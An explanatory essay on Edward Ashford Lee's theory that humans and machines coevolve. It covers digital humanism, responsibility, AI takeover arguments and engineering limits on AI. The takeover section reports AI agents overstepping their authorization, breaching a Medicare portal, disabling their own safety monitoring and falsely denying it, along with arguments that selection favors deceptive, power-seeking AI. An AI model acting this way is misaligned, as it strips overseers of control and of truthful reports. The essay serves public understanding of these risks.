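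Lee rejected the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down human design, which he called digital creationism. He criticized, among others, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had explained human culture by evolution but treated software as a product of intelligent design. Dennett's example was an elevator controller, in which an engineer has planned every response. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, Lee (2018) answered that an elevator controller is unusually simple, and that nobody planned Wikipedia or a banking system in that way. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for a few of the Internet's early protocols, but it had little to do with search engines or YouTube.

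Lee means evolution literally, as a process in which populations of programs reproduce, mutate and survive. To illustrate, he quotes the French philosopher Alain on fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, and a bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. By analogy, Lee suggested in 2018 that teenagers had designed Snapchat, and in 2020 he said the same of Facebook.

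The evidence from programming convincingly shows that no programmer is the sole author of a modern program. It is weaker evidence against design, since an architect who uses standard bricks and windows has still designed the house. The comparison with microbes has a similar weakness, because a programmer usually picks a library to do a particular job, while a virus carries genes without knowing what they will do.

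### Wikipedia as a living process

Lee's working title for *The Coevolution* was *Living Digital Beings*, but the publisher thought the phrase was silly and would undermine a serious message. Lee's favorite example of a living digital being is Wikipedia, and he publicly promised his royalties from the book to the foundation that runs the site.

Wikipedia began on one server in 2001 and now runs on hundreds. None of the original machines remain, much as a person's cells are replaced while the person goes on living. Wikipedia responds to requests, needs electricity as food and repairs itself by detecting vandalism. Computer-controlled air conditioning keeps its servers at a stable temperature, which Lee compares to the way a body regulates its own. He also counts the many other wikis as its descendants. The ancestry is more complicated, because the programmer Ward Cunningham had put the first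 wiki online in 1995. That arguably helps Lee, since it means Wikipedia was itself copied from an earlier design.

A list like this can make the comparison look stronger than it is. Wikipedia needs volunteers and the programs they write to repair it, and it can't set up another wiki. Lee accepts much of this. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution*, he says that machines reproduce mostly with human help, and that calling them living gives them neither rights nor agency. People can also copy software perfectly and send it across the world at the speed of light, which they can't do with any organism.

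Lee built the disagreement into the book. In his guide to the chapters, he recommends chapters 2 and 7 to readers who love an argument, because they contradict each other. He lists ways digital technology resembles living things in chapter 2, then argues in chapter 7 that machines will never resemble people because they are made of the wrong stuff. New Books Network's *Edward Ashford Lee, "The Coevolution"*, an interview hosted by the religious studies scholar John Traphagan, also presents the case for living machines as one side of an argument.

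Lee uses the comparison to change how people think about their own position. He likens computers to the bacteria in the human gut, which are far simpler than their host. People depend on the bacteria, which may even influence what their hosts crave, without intending anything. If Lee is right, a social network can affect its users in a similar way without anyone having planned it.

### Digital humanism

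Lee's interest in these questions led him to Vienna. He credits the term digital humanism to Hannes Werthner, then dean of informatics at TU Wien. Werthner organized workshops to get computer scientists talking with sociologists, psychologists and others. Lee suggested to him that the project resembled the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who reshaped the philosophy of science in the early 20th century. Lee thought technology now needed a philosophy of its own, and that technologists needed to "grow up" and deal with the world around them.

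He spoke at two of the movement's events in 2020, according to TU Wien's *New book by Edward Ashford Lee* (2020). He also taught at the movement's summer school in September 2022. With Werthner, Erich Prem and Carlo Ghezzi, he edited *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2021), a collection of essays by researchers from several fields. A Vienna publisher released the last two chapters of *The Coevolution* in German as a short book, *Co-Evolution* (2023).

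Lee fits awkwardly into the movement in one respect, because putting human interests first seems to require that somebody can steer technology. Lee (2021) contributed *Are We Losing Control?* to the collection, and his answer is no, because "We never had control". He thinks people can still nudge technology, as a gentle push can eventually turn a supertanker. So he may disagree with the other digital humanists mostly about how much steering is possible and where to apply it.

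### Who is responsible?

People can be responsible for what technology does even if it evolves, because selection and deliberate design can work together. Dog breeders start from animals that others have bred, and they can't control every trait, but a breeder who deliberately produces vicious dogs is still responsible for them.

Lee allows for this. In 2018 he wrote that software is "written with a purpose" and that top-down design certainly plays a role. He described programming as partly design and partly husbandry, and he accepted that some safety-critical software, such as aircraft control, has a top-down character. He later made stronger claims. In *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines*, a blog post from April 2020, he gave natural selection at least as big a role as design. In the 2021 essay, he wrote that programmers' tools affect the outcome more than all their deliberate decisions.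 He offers no way of measuring either influence, so his more modest 2018 claim is easier to defend.

In the software business, too, people often decide what gets selected. Suppose a company tries two versions of a news feed and keeps the one that holds users' attention longer. The more addictive version survives, as Lee's theory predicts, but a manager decided how the versions would be judged. One of Lee's own examples has the same problem. In a longer reply to Dennett on the *Plato and the Nerd* website, he describes how Microsoft built its browser into Windows, free of charge, to kill off competing browsers, and he calls this predation. In 2001 a US appeals court held that Microsoft had broken antitrust law, partly because of how it had treated a rival browser.

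Lee wants to spread the blame more widely, without excusing the people in charge. In the 2021 essay, he says Facebook's users share the blame with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the software's design. He argues that a different design might have emerged if users had been happy to pay for social networking. That is plausible, but it doesn't make their shares of the blame equal, because a single user can change almost nothing by paying or leaving, while an executive can change the product for everyone and knows much more about its effects.

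His case against relying on engineers' ethics has a similar gap. Lee (2024) argues in *Are We In Control?* that bad outcomes could follow even if every design decision were ethical. He is probably right that ethical engineers aren't enough, because millions of people use a product in ways its designers can't foresee. But his argument doesn't show that unethical decisions do little harm.

Lee is more convincing when he says that credit and blame are hard to divide. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. The three French artists who offered it had used software that a teenager wrote using a technique invented by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. Lee resolved this by treating the sale itself as the artwork. The artists had added one small but clever idea to others' work, so they deserved some of the credit.

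Machines that act on their own make the problem harder. Lee expects people will sometimes find no human to blame for the damage a machine causes. He argues that holding the machine responsible wouldn't solve this, because a responsible agent must be able to reason about what its actions cause. He thinks only a being with a first-person point of view can do that, and that nobody could ever be sure a machine had one. He leaves it to society to decide how to handle such cases.

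Society already has some ways to do so. Under product liability law in many countries, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody can show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can apply such a rule without deciding whether the machine has a point of view or how much of its design came from evolution.

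## Lee's views on AI takeover and where others disagree

Lee thinks an AI takeover is possible but unlikely, and expects people and machines to grow more dependent on each other instead. His theory of coevolution might seem to imply a takeover, because if technology evolves and nobody controls it, machines could evolve to do without people.

### Why Lee expects symbiosis

Lee argued in his 2020 interview with FUTURES Podcast that machines can't progress quickly if people stop working on them, because people write the software, run it and build the computers. Software that did people serious harm would therefore damage its own means of reproduction. He compared such software to a virus that kills its hosts so quickly that it has little chance to spread.

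People also fight harmful software. After the WannaCry ransomware locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment in May 2017, programmers responded with defenses that Lee compares to antibodies. If people keep suppressing harmful software and supporting useful software, selection should strengthen the symbiosis over time.

Lee still expects plenty to go wrong. He regards ransomware and the harms of social media as illnesses in the relationship between humans and machines, and thinks books that predict doom wrongly describe a war with an alien species. A doctor wouldn't kill all of a patient's gut bacteria because some cause disease, and Lee likewise opposes shutting down every computer, which he thinks would cause mass starvation and more deaths than the coronavirus.

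He worries more about people, whom he calls "the scarier part" of the partnership because they deliberately build technology to harm one another. WannaCry is also an example of this. It spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked, and the US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

Lee's optimism also depends on what people do. In a September 2017 post on the *Plato and the Nerd* website, he advised them to nurture "codependence" with machines. He warned that rapid coevolution is extremely dangerous to individuals, since most software and even entire careers can die out. He also doesn't think anyone can guarantee a good outcome, because he believes people never controlled technology and can only nudge it.

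### The same theory with the opposite conclusion

Dan Hendrycks, director of the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, also applies Darwin's theory to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolution by selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread, and that AI systems will have all three. He expects competition between companies and between armies to drive this selection.

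Suppose one firm has a manager approve every decision its AI makes, while a rival lets its AI act alone. If the rival is faster and cheaper, the first firm has to drop the approvals or lose its customers. Hendrycks expects this kind of pressure to favor systems that deceive people, gain power and protect themselves. He also doubts that cooperation between people and AI will protect us, because cooperation tends to evolve when both sides benefit, and people will have less and less to offer.

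Lee's account of social media fits Hendrycks's argument rather well. In the 2020 interview, Lee said getting people addicted is a powerful way for a technology to spread. So selection can favor software that harms its users, as long as they keep using it. The comparison with deadly viruses rules out only harm that stops the software from spreading.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues agree with Lee that dependence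 on people protects them, but expect that dependence to disappear.

Symbiosis might not preserve human control either. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* describes a proposal that people could become parts of a larger entity coordinated by AI. The researchers compare this to the merger of two microbes that produced complex cells, which Lee also uses as a model for how programs combine. Few people would want the outcome that mitochondria, the descendants of one of those microbes, have had. They have thrived for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell.

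### How long will machines need people?

Lee's case is strongest while machines can't reproduce without human help. He was careful to say in 2020 that they were "currently" very dependent on us. In slides for a 2022 summer school in Vienna, he wrote that machines were developing "an autonomous agency" and a form of self-maintenance. He therefore has reason to take seriously the possibility that they could become less dependent on us.

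Some of the best recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading labs, and it supports Lee for now. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), the lab said that AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

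But the figure is a snapshot, and it doesn't measure how much each person contributed. Someone who designs a new system and someone who corrects one line may both count. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, has since called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

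Machines also need more than code. People still build power stations, make chips and repair data centers, and machines will probably depend on people for this work longer than for code, because robots have improved more slowly than language models. But that dependence may not protect most people. If AI companies needed only a few thousand engineers and technicians, machines would still depend on humans, but the public would have lost its influence, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

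The evidence for Lee's view would be much stronger if the share of changes needing a person, and the time people spend on them, held steady through several generations of much better models. AI's dependence on people would end if a lab could take them out of the process without slowing down, and robots could build and run its data centers. Testing the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would require broader evidence, on whether governments still respond to voters as wages become a smaller share of the economy.

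### Will people stop harmful AI in time?

WannaCry is a less comforting example than Lee suggests. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months before the attack, but many organizations hadn't installed it. People did suppress WannaCry, but only after it had disrupted hospitals. The attack slowed down largely because a researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running, without knowing that this would stop it.

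OpenAI did better in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters also cited reports of more deception and of trouble staying within authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The process Lee describes worked here before the model reached the public, even though the company had a commercial reason to release it.

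Other cases that year went less well. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

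ABC News described two later cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied having done it. In Lee's terms, this is like a disease that attacks the immune system, whereas WannaCry harmed its victims but didn't interfere with the people writing the patches.

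Relying on suppression can also select for whatever gets past it. Lee used antibiotic resistance to show how fast evolution can be, but it also illustrates this problem, because antibiotics kill the bacteria they work on and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Safety tests could have a similar effect if developers discard the models that fail and keep those that have only learned to pass.

The shelved model shows that a company can stop a harmful variant it has recognized. In the incidents, however, people sometimes recognized the problem only after the act, which is tolerable only while the damage is small enough to repair. So the 2026 record supports Lee on illnesses that people can survive, but provides little evidence of whether they would recognize a much more dangerous one in time.

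There would be good evidence for Lee's view if, over several years, agents became more capable while companies found and fixed problems faster. The evidence would be even stronger if companies held back unsafe models when a competitor was ahead. A harmful system that copied itself and survived determined efforts to remove it would be strong evidence against his view.

### Regulating users and opening up models

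Lee thinks that if users help to shape technology, laws should address how people use it as well as how companies design and sell it. In *Are We Losing Control?* he proposes incentives, penalties and public education, and perhaps stronger libel laws. He blames the failure of privacy laws on the assumption that changing how companies behave is enough. People give up their privacy even when the small print states what will happen to their data.

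Lee doubts several popular alternatives. He expects bans on particular technologies to fail and thinks breaking up monopolies could speed up the mutations. He also thinks requiring a human to approve an AI's decisions offers little protection, because the AI may already have influenced that person's thinking.

His evidence from privacy law is weaker than it looks. A consent pop-up leaves the decision to the user, so its failure is little evidence against a law that forbids companies to collect the data. Bans can work. Under a 1987 treaty, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it helped that only a few companies made them. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, which a regulator can inspect far more easily than a billion users. Rules for users also don't cover an agent that does something no user asked for.

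Teaching the public about AI's risks may not change its habits much either. *Let's Talk AI*, by Steffen, Lee and Steffen, reports the results of a questionnaire answered by over 40 professionals after an AI conference. About 61% said they didn't trust AI applications, but 63% used them often or always. If people who know the subject well keep using products they distrust, members of the public who learn about the risks probably will too.

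In the interview with Lee and Steffen, Lee said that AI, like any powerful technology, requires regulation, but that nobody yet knows how to regulate it and even defining the legal terms is hard. He also strongly supported open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that they allow useful applications with no commercial future, and that trying to keep the mechanisms hidden is "probably a fool's errand". The WannaCry attack supports his point about secrecy, since even an intelligence agency couldn't keep the tool behind it from leaking.

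The main objection to openness is that a developer can't recall a model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. Steffen and colleagues, including Lee himself, warn that some technologies can't be successfully restricted after being released without safeguards. This is awkward for Lee's case against a takeover, which relies on people suppressing harmful variants. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't given the model away. Lee's argument for openness is persuasive for models whose worst misuse society can tolerate, but much less persuasive for the most capable ones.

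### What language models changed

Lee wrote in the 2017 post that machines were already better than people at remembering and finding information. But he thought they had two disadvantages. They were digital, so the brain could very likely do things that no computer of the time could, and people had designed them from the top down, which he thought was less powerful than evolution. He expected the second disadvantage to be temporary.

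The models released in 2022 surprised him. In a 2023 interview with Lee and Steffen, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, he was asked to rate AI from 1 (narrow tools) to 10 (systems that surpass people). He answered that the whole range already existed, since no human could match ChatGPT's breadth of knowledge. He was more impressed that an ability to reason had emerged from token prediction, in which a model learns to guess the next word or piece of a word. This suggested to him that the brain may also be "fundamentally a prediction engine", and that people may have developed logic to predict better.

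This is compatible with his attack on dataism, the belief that minds are at root digital computation. Even if a digital machine can reason by predicting, and the brain is a prediction engine, the brain need not be digital, because different kinds of machine can make the same prediction. In the 19th century, engineers predicted tides with wheels and pulleys that moved continuously, whereas a laptop does it with digital arithmetic.

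The attack on dataism has lost some of its practical importance, though. Reasoning and creative work once seemed likely to be things only a brain could do, but digital machines now do both. The main remaining candidates are physical skill and sentience, which are the subjects of Lee's later talks.

Lee discussed robots controlled by neural networks in a lecture in Dortmund on February 20, 2025 (RC Trust, *Distinguished Lecture Series Trustworthy AI*, 2025). His abstract says such robots may become sentient because they can act to learn what happens (TU Dortmund, *Will Embodied AI Become Sentient?*). They might then reason about causes well enough to be held responsible, though he thinks nobody could ever be sure that a robot was sentient.

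To explain why, he used a thought experiment from cryptography, which TU Dortmund's *Berkeley Professor Discusses Sentience of AI* describes. A circular tunnel has two entrances, A and B, and a locked gate at the back. Shah wants to convince Mick that she knows the gate's password without revealing it. She enters by one side while Mick isn't looking, and he then calls out the side she should come out of. Without the password, she would succeed half the time, so her chance of passing ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024. Mick is eventually convinced, but someone watching can't be, because the two could have agreed on the sides beforehand.

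The example shows that, by taking part, a person can learn something an observer can't confirm, but it is less helpful on sentience. Mick learns from the game because he knows that only the password opens the gate, whereas nobody knows of any behavior that only a sentient robot could produce.

Lee still holds that reality is more than digital information. He defended this view in a lecture on March 5, 2026, announced in RC Trust's *Is reality fully captured by data* (2026), and in a keynote for the 2026 AISoLA conference. The keynote's abstract, in AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers*, suggests that robots lag behind language models for a deeper reason than a shortage of training data. On this view, observation can capture only a small part of the information in the physical world, so a robot may have to practice riding a bicycle to learn how.

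He may be right about the bicycle, but his explanation is doubtful. A robot's sensors are noisy too, so by Lee's own argument from Shannon, its computer receives only a finite number of bits while it rides. Practice is valuable because it lets the robot choose what to try next and see the result, but a digital machine can do that.

### "Certainty vs. Intelligence"

Engineers want proof that a self-driving car will be safe, and they also want it to cope with situations that nobody foresaw. Lee argued in 2024 that these goals may be fundamentally incompatible. His abstract for the talk "Certainty vs. Intelligence", in AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* for that year, offers two arguments. He calls the first one rather trivial. It relies on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives:

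P(S | O) = P(O | S) × P(S) / P(O)

P(S) is the probability of a statement S before an observation O, and P(S | O) is its probability afterwards. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a car will stay in its lane, then sees something 50 times more likely if that belief is false than if it is true. P(S) is 0.99, and P(S | O) is 0.99 / (0.99 + 50 × 0.01), or about 0.66. A second observation of the same strength, independent of the first, lowers the probability to about 0.04. But if the engineer starts with a probability of exactly 1, the result is 1 / (1 + 50 × 0), which is still 1, and no other evidence would lower it either.

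An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why this could matter. Another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A system that gave zero probability to a person being under the car could never learn from its sensors that someone was there.

But the argument applies only to complete certainty. An engineer who puts the chance of being wrong at one in a billion can still learn, and six independent observations like the one above would cut the engineer's confidence in being right to about 0.06. Being certain of one thing also doesn't prevent learning about another. A car can learn to recognize cyclists while its engineers remain certain that its software will never request more than a set speed.

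In his second, more ambitious argument, Lee suggests that people invented logic and mathematics because they help with prediction, though they are usually thought of as the foundations of intelligence. In *Certainty or Intelligence*, slides for an April 2024 talk, Lee (2024) supports this with language models. GPT-4 did algebra by predicting tokens, without using the computer's reliable arithmetic. It got one problem wrong, then solved it when asked to break it into steps. Lee compared its mistakes to a graduate student's, though newer models have improved past that level.

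Lee argues that knowing every operation inside a neural network doesn't explain its behavior. He defines an explanation as a short algorithm whose rules people agree on. A person can follow only a few steps of reasoning, so a list of a trillion multiplications doesn't help someone understand why a car turned left. He therefore doubts that laws requiring companies to disclose their algorithms, or to explain a machine's decisions, will provide certainty.

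But a proof about a program is valid whether people discovered logic or invented it. Lee's practical objection is stronger. He points out that proof methods show little promise of scaling to large neural networks, and that they give confidence in a model rather than in the physical system. David Dill, a Stanford specialist in these methods, is more hopeful about the work involved. In his 2026 keynote abstract for AISoLA, he says AI coding agents could do much of it faster than people. But he also says that defining correct behavior is a huge problem, which faster proofs don't solve.

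By September 2025, Lee was asking the more practical question of how to get the advantages of intelligence "with acceptable risk", as he put it in the abstract of a talk for the Dutch computer science community, published by IPN (2025). His 2024 slides had already suggested that engineers could treat an AI as a noisy sensor, which they are used to handling, or limit what it can do, much as an aircraft's flight computer limits a pilot. For example, an AI might choose a delivery robot's route while a small, separate program caps its speed. An engineer doesn't need to understand the AI to prove that the program never requests a speed above the cap, but can't prove that the robot will choose sensible routes.

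Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, tried a related approach with Lingua Franca. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 10 meters per second from 100 meters away. A language model checked the driver's behavior every 100 milliseconds and could issue a warning or apply the brakes. If the model's output came too late, a separate handler could take over and, for example, make an emergency stop.

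Given the same driver behavior and model outputs at the same times, the simulated car always behaved the same way. But with the smallest of the three models, which had 1 billion parameters, the car failed to stop at the sign. Prahlad and colleagues had put the rule for when to brake in the model's instructions, so a weak model could get it wrong. A few lines of ordinary code comparing speed with distance could have enforced the same rule, and an engineer could have proved that code correct.
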